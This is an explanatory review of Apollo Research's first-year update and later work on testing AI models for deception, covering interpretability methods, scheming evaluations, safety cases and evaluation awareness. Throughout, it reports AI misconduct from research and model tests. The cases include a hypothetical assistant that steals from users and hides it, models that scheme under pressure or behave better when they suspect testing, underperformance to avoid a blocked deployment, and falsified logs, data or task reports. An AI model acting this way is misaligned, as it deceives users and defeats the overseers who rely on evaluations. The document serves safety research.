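# Apollo Research's one-year update: lessons from building an AI safety research organization

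## What Apollo Research set out to do and what it reported after a year

Apollo Research is a London organization that tests AI models for deception. On 29 May 2024, it published a review of its first year on its website. Marius Hobbhahn, its chief executive, posted the same text that day as *Apollo Research 1-year update* (2024) on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical AI safety research. The forum's *Apollo Research (org)* page and its counterpart on LessWrong, a sister site with a wider readership, list the same eleven authors. Six of them also signed the organization's 2023 announcement.

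The review begins with a summary, then describes the completed work and plans of three teams (evaluations, interpretability and governance). It then covers staff, money, challenges and goals. Apollo Research (2024) conceded in the review that keeping its interpretability work private had greater downsides than expected, that some projects had been too ambitious, and that it should have appointed advisors sooner. Fundraising had also taken far more of its leaders' time than they had planned.

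### Deceptive alignment, and how one might test for it

In *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023), Apollo defined the main terms it uses in its work. An AI is aligned when its goals match those its designers intended or endorsed. Strategic deception is a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A model is deceptively aligned when it has misaligned goals and uses strategic deception to achieve them.

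Apollo gives the example of a personal assistant that a company trains to be helpful, harmless and honest. The assistant behaves that way in tests, but training has also given it an unintended goal of accumulating resources. So it helps whenever the company needs help, steals from its users whenever they are unaware of it, and hides the thefts. The company can therefore learn very little from the tests about how the assistant will behave afterwards. Students deceive their professor in much the same way when they feign interest in a subject until they have passed the exam.

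The definition is narrow and depends on what the model aims at. A model that lies to customers because its designers secretly told it to is not deceptively aligned, since it does what they intend. Neither is a model that deceives in one experiment but stops once someone edits its instructions to ask for honesty; Apollo would say only that it had shown instances of the behaviour. But a model that behaves perfectly because its designers would certainly catch any misbehaviour still counts as deceptively aligned. Deceptive alignment is therefore hard to test for, since even a long record of good behaviour can't rule it out.

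An evaluation, or eval, tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. To test for misalignment, researchers usually stage a situation. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes how they give a model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information, then add conflicting instructions, a threat of shutdown or an opportunity to evade oversight. A behavioural evaluation looks only at what the model says and does in response. In a late 2023 interview with the British magazine Prospect, Hobbhahn compared this to psychology, where one observes behaviour and draws inferences from it while treating the system itself as a black box.

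Interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, which include its weights (the numbers fixed in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). A white-box evaluation is a test that uses these as well as the model's outputs.

Apollo wanted both kinds of test because its founders expected, as they wrote in 2023, that sufficiently capable models would be able to fool every behavioural test. Models have since moved in that direction, though they are still some way from fooling every such test. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is under test, increasingly affects black-box tests for deception. A 2025 interview with Hobbhahn on the 80,000 Hours podcast opened with a related finding from Apollo's research, that models tend to scheme less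 when they think someone is testing them. Scheming, Apollo's later and more usual word for what a deceptively aligned model does, means covertly pursuing misaligned goals. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells and studies such tests. But the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also found that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

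### The plan of May 2023

*Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023), posted on LessWrong on 30 May 2023, gives the fullest statement of the original plan. It lists eight starting members: Hobbhahn, Beren Millidge, Lee Sharkey, Chris Akin, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer. The working team was smaller because Millidge had already left, on good terms, and Scheurer was not due to join for a few months.

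The founders held that detecting deception in real models was the most important and most tractable step against catastrophic risk from AI. They argued that many possible remedies require detecting deception first. With a way to measure deception, researchers can tell whether an alignment method has worked, lawmakers can look at a concrete failure, and a company can learn about its own model before releasing it. These are decent reasons to think detection is important, but they do not show that it is tractable, and the founders themselves thought that interpretability was not yet ready for use on the most advanced models. A reader, M. Y. Zuo, asked under the post for the reasoning on both points and got no answer there.

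On the behavioural side, Apollo planned to break deception into parts and test each one separately. It would test whether a model has goals, can reason about means to an end, and understands its own situation. This makes measurement easier. It was also a safety precaution, because some critics worry that an organization looking for dangerous abilities might create them. Hobbhahn and colleagues compared this approach to pointing out that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but cannot build one. They did not rule out testing for deception directly, in controlled settings, if that turned out to be the best strategy.

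Another reader, Lukas Finnveden, asked whether Apollo meant to measure if a model could deceive when pushed or if it was inclined to deceive without a push. Hobbhahn replied that Apollo would do both, in stages. It would first look for components of deceptive ability, with a lot of "handholding" from the testers, and then for more general deceptive ability with the same help. Next it would withdraw the help step by step and see whether the deception persisted. After that, it would study which training methods make models more deceptive. A first-year demonstration that a model can deceive in a staged setting therefore belongs to the early steps and shows little about what models do unprompted.

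The interpretability team was developing a new method and doing further work on superposition, the tendency of neural networks to store several concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. Early experiments looked promising, and the team's stated priority was to scale them up and "fail fast".

### Four routes to an effect

Hobbhahn and colleagues expected all this to do good in four ways.

The research route depended least on other organizations. If the work succeeded, academics and AI companies could adopt the methods even if no company ever gave Apollo access to its models. The founders added that they would control which results they published, in case some could do harm.

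Apollo planned to act as a third-party evaluator, helping companies trying to build artificial general intelligence find out whether a model was or could become strategically deceptive. This would make the release of such a model less likely. The founders acknowledged that the extent of this auditing would depend on the access companies gave them. They hoped to work out arrangements that would let a company open up a model's internals without risking its trade secrets. Apollo is still working out this access. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months.

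Apollo's founders wanted AI companies to have to show that their models were safe, as makers of drugs and aircraft must. In 2023, as they saw it, the burden of proof was on safety researchers to show that a model was dangerous. A convincing demonstration of deception in a controlled setting might help shift that burden, and would also give alignment researchers a real example to work on.

The governance route was the least specific of the four. Apollo would lend technical expertise to people writing guidelines and laws, for instance by suggesting standards for evaluations or clarifying what it means for an AI to be deceptive.

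The founders did not think any of this would make advanced AI safe by itself, because someone would still have to solve the alignment problem. Good detection would give developers more attempts at solving it. A developer who catches a deceptive model before release can go back and try again, but one who misses it might not get another chance.

As part of the auditing route, Apollo pledged that if it built the best tools it could, used them on potentially dangerous models and found them insufficient, it would use its knowledge and position to make this widely known and would argue for preventing the development of such models. The pledge is unusual for an evaluator, because it commits Apollo to publicly criticizing its own product. It is also loose, because the founders set no threshold for "insufficient" and no date, and they left the verdict to themselves. The shorter announcement on the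 organization's own site, Apollo Research (2023), omits the pledge. Two statements from September 2026 are relevant to it. Hobbhahn described the decline of detection tools in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), and Apollo judged in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers have too little access.

The pledge also covers only failures of the tools. A reader posting as Orpheus16 asked what should happen once a test works and finds a dangerous capability, and Sharkey agreed that the question was neglected.

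### How Apollo differed from ARC Evals

ARC Evals, then a team inside the Alignment Research Center and now the independent nonprofit METR, was already testing advanced models for dangerous abilities when Apollo started. Hobbhahn and colleagues called their own approach "narrow and deep" and ARC's "broad and less deep". ARC Evals looked at a wide range of abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself, acquire resources or seek power. Apollo planned to begin with deception and the abilities it requires.

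The two groups' methods also differed. Apollo meant to combine behavioural tests, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and interpretability from the start, and to do basic interpretability research. ARC Evals, as far as Apollo's founders knew, still relied mostly on behavioural tools. This is Apollo's description of ARC Evals, written partly to explain to donors and applicants why a second group should exist. But the founders also wrote that a second, somewhat independent team of evaluators would be worth having even if both used the same methods.

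### What Apollo reported in May 2024

The table gives the main items in the review, under Apollo's own headings.

| Area | Reported output, first year |
|---|---|
| Evaluations | Deception demonstration for the UK AI Safety Summit, with a paper; deception evals under contract to the UK AI Safety Institute; adversarial testing of OpenAI's fine-tuning service; *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*; *A Theory of Change for AI Auditing*; a starter guide to evals; in-house evals software |
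| Interpretability | Paper on end-to-end sparse dictionary learning; two papers on the Local Interaction Basis and its theory; *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, with outside collaborators; the *Sparsify* research agenda; supervision of several junior researchers' projects |
| Governance | Recommendations for the UK summit and the UK institute; responses to official requests from the US, Singapore and the UN; membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium; meetings in Washington; outreach to the EU AI Office |
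| Operations | Growth from 7 to 15 full-time staff; seven philanthropic funding sources; two commercial contracts; spending within 2% of budget for two quarters |

The list includes work on every route in the 2023 plan, with the least on auditing. Apollo had built tests for a government and probed one company's fine-tuning service, but it did not report examining a leading company's new model for deception before release, which is what the founders had meant by an audit. The list also mixes papers, which anyone can read and criticize, with activities such as a meeting in Washington, and the review gives no sign of what that meeting changed.

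Apollo owned up to the following in the same document:

- It did not share its interpretability work for the first six months, for fear of speeding up AI capabilities, and so went without outside feedback.
- It scoped some projects too widely, including a new interpretability framework and an attempt to show deceptive alignment arising in training from start to finish.
- It tried to scale its interpretability method to large models before it was sure of the results on toy ones.
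- It had no official advisors for the first nine months.
- Its leaders lost much of their working time to fundraising.

Apollo regretted some of these more than others. The lack of advisors is the only item in the "Challenges" section that it called a mistake outright. It was "unsure if this was the right call" to be secretive, given what it knew at the time, and it defended ambitious projects while admitting that some "might have been too widely scoped". The premature scaling appears outside that section, among the completed work. Fundraising looks more like a constraint than an error.

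Some of Apollo's first-year problems came from the plan itself rather than from a failure to follow it. In 2023, the founders had said that they would restrict what they published and that their main priority was scaling up the interpretability experiments. They had also said that a lack of money was holding them back.

The review is a self-report, and Apollo uses its summary to ask for funding. Apollo chose which successes and problems to report to a readership that included possible donors. Outsiders can check the papers, but they can't easily check the claims that new staff were ready for core projects within a week or two, or that the advisors had already helped. The admissions deserve somewhat more trust than the successes because most of them did not benefit Apollo. The complaint about fundraising is an exception, since it also supports the case for a grant. The review does not measure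 the damage from the problems it describes. Apollo Research wrote that secrecy had "incurred larger costs than anticipated" but gave no figure in months or money.

Apollo later published its *18-month update* (2024) on 13 December 2024, a notice of its change of legal form (Apollo Research, 2026) on 20 January 2026, and *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) on 13 May 2026.

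## The interpretability project: secrecy, scope and a negative result

Apollo's founders expected capable models to fool every purely behavioural test, but they thought interpretability was too immature to use on the largest models. So in 2023 Hobbhahn and colleagues split their small team into two groups. One built behavioural evaluations for the models available then, while the other did basic research that might eventually make white-box evaluations possible. The founders planned to merge the results into a single set of tests.

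Interpretability and evaluations were both substantial parts of Apollo Research's work. In an August 2023 hiring post, it said it hoped to make one to three offers for interpretability and two to four for evaluations. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, explained his support for a grant to Apollo under *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, a page on the charitable funding platform Manifund. He was enthusiastic about both deception evaluations and interpretability, and most enthusiastic about combining them.

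The argument for running interpretability research and behavioural evaluations at the same time is that basic research takes years. If behavioural tests stop working once models are capable enough, work on the alternative has to start well before then. But an interpretability team without a working method can do little to help its evaluation colleagues, and the team's most ambitious project of the first year did not produce one.

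### How the Local Interaction Basis works

That project was the Local Interaction Basis, or LIB. A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of activations, one number per neuron. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) started from the common view that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. So instead of reading the network neuron by neuron, they looked for directions in the space, each a weighted mix of neurons, that stand for one thing the network computes with (a "feature"). A full set of such directions is a basis. Changing the basis gives the same point new coordinates.

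The choice of basis came from a theory that Apollo published alongside the method. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, but many different parameter settings produce exactly the same behaviour. The theory calls this freedom degeneracy and holds that removing it should leave the structure the network actually needs. In a forum post also titled *The Local Interaction Basis*, the researchers listed three sources of degeneracy: linear dependence among activations, linear dependence among gradients, and neurons that fire on exactly the same inputs. LIB deals with the first two.

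1. The researchers choose some layers, run a dataset through the network and record the activations.
2. In each layer they apply principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the directions along which data vary most. They drop directions with almost no variance and rescale the others to equal variance.
3. Working backwards from the output, they compute the Jacobian between each layer and the next. This is a table of how much each feature in the later layer changes when one nudges each direction in the earlier layer. They stack the tables for all data points and use singular value decomposition to find the directions with the most effect on the next layer. These become the new basis. Directions with almost no effect drop out, and the rest get a scale that matches their effect.
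4. They draw an interaction graph, in which each node is a feature and each edge shows how strongly one feature influences another in the next layer. The strength on one input is the earlier feature's value times the average gradient of the later feature, as the whole layer's activations grow from zero to their actual values. The researchers then take the root mean square over the dataset.
5. They delete edges, weakest first, until performance falls below a threshold. The fewer edges the network needs, the "sparser" its interactions, and the easier it should be to follow what it does. A clustering algorithm then looks for modules, groups of features that interact mainly with each other.

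The third step is new and lets LIB discard directions that have no influence on anything later in the network, even if they vary a great deal and PCA would therefore keep them. The researchers also hoped this step would make interactions as sparse as possible, but they had not proved this for a whole dataset.

LIB assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, and no basis of this kind can separate them. The team knew this, but they wanted to begin with the simplest version of the theory and to bet on something different from the rest of the field. Their approach also differed from that of their own colleagues Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, who had proposed the sparse autoencoder, a tool for undoing superposition, in December 2022. Apollo was therefore pursuing both approaches, which seems a sensible way for a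 small group to spread its risk.

### What LIB found

Bushnaq and colleagues compared LIB with plain PCA on four networks.

| Network | Interactions, LIB against PCA | Features, LIB against PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that does modular addition (5 training runs) | Fewer edges across the attention layer in all 5 runs, across the feed-forward layer in 3 | About 3 irrelevant features in the middle layer against 14; no consistent gain in clarity |
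| CIFAR-10 image classifier (5 runs) | Fewer edges in every layer and every run | One direction separates animals from vehicles; PCA spreads the distinction over several |
| Tinystories-1M, a language model with 1 million parameters | Fewer edges in attention and feed-forward layers | No easier to interpret |
| GPT2-small, a language model with 85 million parameters | Slightly fewer edges, with noisy results | No easier to interpret |

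Modular addition is a good test because researchers already know how transformers solve it. The network adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, using waves of a few frequencies. A clear feature should therefore track a single frequency. Over the five runs, 74 of LIB's leading features did so, compared with 68 of PCA's, but one run accounts for all of LIB's lead. The clustering found sensible modules in only some runs. The researchers say that the tidy graph in the paper comes from the simplest of the five networks.

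The best result came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Keeping only 25 edges between each pair of layers left accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The animal-or-vehicle direction in the final layer separated the two groups almost as well as the network's full output (0.932 against 0.946, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The researchers tested whether the network used this direction by setting it, for each image, to the typical value for the correct group. Overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is unsurprising because the intervention gives the network part of the answer, but the result does show that the direction affects what the network does next. However, the classifier was weak, and its 47.6% accuracy was not far above the 41% that a simple pixel-based method reaches.

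On GPT2-small, the method found almost nothing that PCA did not. The first four LIB directions tracked a word's position in the text, and PCA found these too. The team looked at a random selection of the other directions and could not make much sense of them. One responded most to the beginnings of surnames and brand names such as "Tupperware", but with many exceptions. With either basis, the researchers could delete 80 to 95% of the interactions before the loss rose by 0.1, but the remaining graph was still too dense to read. They found no modules. Sparsity results were better on Tinystories-1M, perhaps because the team could use more data there, but they did not repeat the larger run on GPT2-small. Even increasing the share of interactions removed from 80% to 90% would not have been enough for their purposes.

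PCA is also a weak baseline. The researchers judged that sparse autoencoders found features that were easier to understand than LIB's. Their best guess was that LIB failed because its central assumption is wrong for language models, which do seem to have more features than dimensions. A reader of the post *The Local Interaction Basis* suggested another cause, that gradients miss interactions when part of the network saturates and stops responding to small changes. The reply was that measuring gradients along a whole path, instead of at one point, had given similar results.

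### The narrower project

Three days before the LIB post, Apollo had posted much less ambitious work, which succeeded. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations, rewrites them as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Standard training rewards accurate rebuilding. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that this is the wrong objective, because an autoencoder can use much of its capacity on details of the activations that don't affect the network's output.

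Their remedy was to put the rebuilt activations back into the network, run the remaining layers, and compare the final output with the original. The training objective is

L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖Enc(a)‖₁

Here y is the original network's output, a probability for each possible next word, and ŷ is the output with the autoencoder in place. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. The second term adds up the activity of all the features for the activations a, so it penalizes using many features at once, and φ sets the size of the penalty. Training changes only the autoencoder.

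In one layer of GPT2-small, the standard autoencoder needed about 69 active features per word and the new one about 28, for practically the same rise in loss. At an equal number of active features, the new method's rise in loss was less than 45% of the standard one's. The new method took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. Its rebuilt activations could also produce the right output through computations that the original network does not use. Braun and colleagues therefore tried a version that also had to match the original activations in later layers. This version needed about 37 active features per word, stayed much closer to the original network's computations, and gave features at least as interpretable as the standard ones.

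Apollo's narrow project improved an existing tool, the sparse autoencoder, but its own staff came to distrust the approach. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, the lead researcher on LIB argued that inserting even the best sparse autoencoders into a model usually does far more damage than the published figures suggest. A small rise in loss can leave a model performing like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

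### Were these the right lessons?

In an August 2023 hiring post, Apollo Research wrote that it was pursuing a new approach to interpretability but would not yet discuss it publicly because of "potential infohazard concerns". An infohazard is information whose spread could do harm, in this case by helping others build more capable AI. Apollo also wrote that it had settled on a good research agenda and lacked people rather than ideas. Outside critics could have tested that judgment if Apollo had shared its approach.

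In its review, Apollo Research was unsure whether its six months of secrecy had been a mistake at the time, and that doubt seems fair. In hindsight, the worry about publishing looks misplaced, since LIB hardly helps interpret GPT2-small and was unlikely to speed up anyone's work. But nobody had that result in mid-2023, and a working version of LIB might have been worth keeping secret.

Secrecy also seems unlikely to have caused the negative result. The team had chosen its riskiest assumption deliberately, and it shared an office with people who had helped invent the rival approach. The project also had outside contributors. The paper's contribution statement credits two independent researchers, Jörn Stöhler and Avery Griffin, with work on much earlier versions of the code, and Kaarel Hänni of Cadenza Labs with refinements to the theory. More openness would probably have revealed the negative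 result sooner, but it is less clear that it would have changed it.

The complaint about scope is easier to support. Apollo tried to build a new theory and a new technique together in about nine months, and found that it could not check the parts separately. The negative result on GPT2-small could have come from the assumption about superposition, the unproven choice of directions, the amount of data or the way the team measured interactions, and the researchers could only "speculate" about which. Braun and colleagues changed only the training objective in a method with an established baseline, so they knew what caused the change in their results.

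Apollo's premature scaling to large models stemmed from the 2023 plan. Hobbhahn had already analysed GPT2-small with earlier versions of the method. The toy results included warning signs. On modular addition, where the right answer was known, LIB's features were no clearer than PCA's and the search for modules was unreliable.

Still, more work on toy models could not have settled whether language models rely on superposition, which LIB by construction cannot represent. The project probably failed because it assumed they don't. Testing that assumption required looking at language models, and a quick, rough test on GPT2-small was a reasonable way to do it. The mistake was more likely investing in scaling the whole method while its parts were still uncertain.

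### From activations to parameters

By December 2024, Apollo Research reported that sharing its work earlier had been beneficial and that it had narrowed its projects without lowering its ambitions. The interpretability team had spent six months on a new method, using only toy problems built to test its design choices.

The new method splits up a network's parameters, which carry out its computation, instead of its activations, which are the results. The team published it as attribution-based parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025). Sharkey told Filan (2025), in *41*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that it grew out of his dissatisfaction with sparse autoencoders and Bushnaq's ideas about how one might decompose a network.

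Bushnaq gave an example of why this could matter. Suppose a model knows a thousand animals and represents each as a combination of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, and others use size, whether the object is an elephant or a house. Describing the activations by animal makes the circuits that use attributes look complicated, and describing them by attribute does the same to the animal circuits. No single set of directions suits both, so Bushnaq proposed finding the circuits first and identifying the features from them.

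The method treats all the network's parameters as one long vector and looks for a set of vectors, ideally one per mechanism, that add up to it. As few of these vectors as possible should be needed for any given input, and each should be simple. The team defined simple as using matrices of low rank, which roughly means that they do few separate things to their input. Without the simplicity condition, a single vector containing the entire network would meet the other two.

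In training, the method runs the whole network on an input and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then runs the network again with only the top contributors and adjusts them to reproduce the original output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced a successor that June in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, where they acknowledged that the earlier method took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings.

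The initials SPD can refer to two different methods. In December 2024 Apollo used them for its unpublished "Sparse Parameter Decomposition", which, from the description, appears to be the attribution-based method of January 2025. They also stand for stochastic parameter decomposition, the later successor to that method.

The team's other project came closer to the original goal of a white-box deception test. The team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognize when the model was being deceptive. In December 2024 Apollo Research reached the preliminary conclusion that probes could add one layer of defence among several but were not reliable enough alone. A link to the paper, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, appeared on LessWrong on 6 February 2025. The first real link between Apollo's two arms therefore came from a simple existing technique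 and did not depend on the fundamental research succeeding.

### The end of the team

In the same December 2024 report, Apollo set out plans to expand. It argued that most interpretability research followed the leading AI companies' research directions, and that the field needed an organization outside those companies to improve and attack its methods. Apollo wanted to be that organization and was looking for a large funder.

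Six months later the team's leaders had left. Sharkey had recently moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company, when Filan interviewed him in June 2025. Bushnaq and Braun were also there by the time *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* came out that month. The paper notes that Bushnaq and colleagues did most of the work at Apollo. Heimersheim moved to the research organization FAR.AI and then to Google DeepMind, according to the profile *Stefan Heimersheim*. When Apollo announced its change of legal form in January 2026, it promised more investment in research, evaluations and governance, and did not mention interpretability. Its May 2026 update has no section on interpretability either.

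The reason does not appear to be public. Money may have played a part, given the search for a large funder, and so may the chance to continue the same research at Goodfire.

The research continued at Goodfire, where Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published a further version of the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026. According to the accompanying post of the same title, they used it to decompose a small language model, including the attention layers that had given earlier methods trouble. In their own work, the former Apollo researchers took about a year and a half to get from toy problems to a language model.

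Apollo's earlier concern about advancing capabilities has also been raised about Goodfire, the researchers' new employer. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, describes Goodfire as a company that uses interpretability to improve capabilities, and cites the move of two Apollo cofounders there as evidence that evaluators are too close to the industry. A commenter called the description unfair because it covers only part of Goodfire's work, but agreed that the company does some capabilities work and wished it did less.

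## Evaluations and work with governments: what was planned and what came of it

Apollo's evaluations team had results to show long before its interpretability team did. For the UK AI Safety Summit, the meeting of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the evaluations team built a demonstration that large language models can strategically deceive their primary users under pressure. Apollo reported that key decision-makers saw it there. Yoshua Bengio referred to it in a statement for the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer convened. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, mentioned it in a speech on AI and law. The BBC and Bloomberg also mentioned it, and a workshop at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, accepted it for a talk.

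The demonstration got a lot of attention for a five-month-old group, but it is unclear whether it helped shift the burden of proof onto developers, as the founders had hoped.

### Four projects and where they went

In May 2024 the evaluations team was working on four projects. None of them survived in quite the form Apollo described.

| Project | Plan in May 2024 | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
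| Deception framework | Set out an adequate response to a possibly scheming model, and when to trigger it | Work on safety cases from November 2024; four claims for developers to support, October 2026 |
| Deception-related evals | Test for precursors of scheming, such as situational awareness | Tests of OpenAI models from August 2024; a finding on six models that December; a later note that the precursor tests predicted scheming results poorly |
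| Model organisms | Find out whether outcome-based training makes models deceptively aligned | Apollo cut the project down; in 2026 it studied related effects in OpenAI's training runs |
| Software | Keep extending the in-house evals software | Apollo switched to the UK institute's Inspect framework in November 2024 |

Apollo also called the deception framework a responsible scaling policy, a document in which an AI company commits to certain safeguards once its models become dangerous enough. By November 2024 the emphasis had moved to how a company could argue that its model is safe. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketched such a "safety case", a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. The co-authors included people from the UK AI Safety Institute, METR and Redwood Research,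 so the idea had some support outside Apollo from the start.

A developer could argue that its model cannot reason its way through a scheme, that the model could not do serious harm by scheming, or that the developer's controls would hold even against a competent schemer. The inability argument held for about a month, until Apollo Research reported in December 2024 that several of six leading models could scheme when strongly nudged towards a goal. Apollo concluded that developers could no longer rely on a general claim of inability and recommended that they monitor the written reasoning of their most capable models. It then planned to test whether models could cause harm, for example by training a hidden backdoor into another AI system or steering a safety researcher's work.

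The argument that a model is unable to cause harm has since weakened. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, a page that lists its papers and model tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost perfectly in February 2026 on tasks that measure the ability to sabotage AI research, beating the human baselines. That leaves developers relying more on control and on evidence that a model has no inclination to scheme.

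The precursor tests came from the 2023 plan to break deception into parts and test each one. Apollo ran 14 such tasks on GPT-4o in August 2024. The model reasoned well about other people's beliefs in question-and-answer tests but poorly about itself and others when it had to act as an agent, so Apollo judged it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Apollo later published a research note titled *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power for our in-context scheming evals*. This finding is a serious problem for the original plan, because a poor score on the precursor tests is reassuring only if it predicts a poor score on tests of scheming itself.

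The direct scheming tests have a weakness too. Apollo Research wrote that they make it hard to separate what models can do from what they are inclined to do, and that it knew this when it published them. Hobbhahn had said in 2023 that Apollo would separate the two by gradually withdrawing the testers' help, but two years later its main set of tests still mixed them.

The change of software mattered least. In May 2024 Apollo intended to keep improving its own system for building and running tests. On 13 November it announced that it would instead adopt Inspect, which the UK institute gives away, and contribute features to it. A group of about twenty people gains little from maintaining its own version of free software, and the UK institute was also a client. If Apollo made a mistake, it was building its own system in the first place, and that is clear only in hindsight.

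### The model organism that proved too large

Apollo's most ambitious evaluation project was about how deceptive alignment arises. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model mainly for its results rather than for how it gets them. This might make the model more consequentialist, meaning more inclined to pick whatever action best serves a goal, and such a model might deceive people in other settings whenever deception served the goal. Apollo wanted to show the whole process, from ordinary outcome-based training to a deceptively aligned model.

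This was too much because the researchers would have had to train a model until it acquired a goal nobody had given it, show that the goal persisted in new situations, and show that the model deceived people to protect it. They would also have had to rule out that they had planted the deception themselves. A failure at any point would leave the rest untested, much as in the interpretability project. Apollo admitted that the work was larger than it had anticipated, "even with our expectations at the start", and cut it to a small part of the original question. In its 18-month update of December 2024, model organisms appeared only as an example under future goals.

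In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo and OpenAI, returned to the question in a more tractable form in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader preferred. Apollo described this as evidence that production reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. A model that tries to please its grader isn't necessarily deceptively aligned, but it may behave well in tests for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. That possibility was a large part of what the 2024 project aimed to study.

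The difference was that Apollo had to build its own example to study in 2024, but by 2026 it had access to one that OpenAI had produced in the normal course of business, at a scale Apollo could not have afforded. Apollo Research made a similar point in May 2026, when it said that questions about how models game oversight were far easier to study than a year earlier because natural examples now exist. So scaling down in 2024 was probably right, and better scoping alone would not have got Apollo to the later result.

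### Evaluation awareness

Access to intermediate versions of o3 also let researchers watch evaluation awareness develop. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning before any safety training. The model's output mentioned being in an alignment test in 2% of such tests at the start and 20.6% by the end, although this stretch of training included no alignment tests.

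They also measured a broader category they called metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For example, the reasoning might address whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code, or whether anyone can check a survey answer. Metagaming increased in both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in one test the share of runs with metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

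In one version of a test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block it. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in the first version, which gave it a reason to underperform.

These results do not show that reinforcement learning made o3 scheme. In a test of whether the model would falsify survey answers about power-seeking, the rate of misaligned actions rose and fell and ended close to where it began. The safety training that followed had mixed effects. In a test that gives the model a reason to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had become better behaved or had stopped writing down its thoughts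 about oversight. In the underperformance test, both figures rose, metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

A good result is now harder for an evaluator to interpret because it has at least two possible explanations, and the written reasoning that might distinguish between them could become less informative. Apollo has encountered this problem in several companies' models. It reported strong evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and in May 2026 it found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had seen so far.

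In May 2026 Apollo announced that it had responded by shifting its research agenda from scheming evals to what it calls the Science of Scheming, the study of whether and how scheming will arise in future systems. The two central questions are whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against such preferences will fail. Evals are now the second priority because, Apollo said, they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do." The founders had expected interpretability to make up for the failings of behavioural tests. Three years on, Apollo relies mostly on studying training itself for this, which requires the companies' cooperation.

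### Getting inside the companies

In its first year, Apollo got little of the access its founders wanted. Besides the UK contract and the work on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the only other such work it reported was advising an unnamed AI company on the deceptive alignment section of a scaling policy.

Apollo's model testing increased sharply soon after the review. Its list of tests has 16 entries between August 2024 and July 2026: twelve for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. In December 2024 Apollo also described partnerships with Google DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft, but none of their models is on the list. This is far more auditing than Apollo could report in May 2024, but it depends heavily on OpenAI.

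Many of the verdicts are relative, and a model can be no worse than its predecessor without being good. Apollo found GPT-5.4's rates of deception and sabotage comparable to those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2. It found GPT-5.2 broadly comparable to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks or denied what it had done. As late as December 2025, Apollo also judged a new OpenAI model unlikely to be capable of catastrophic harm through scheming, but its published summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026 only compare the models with others.

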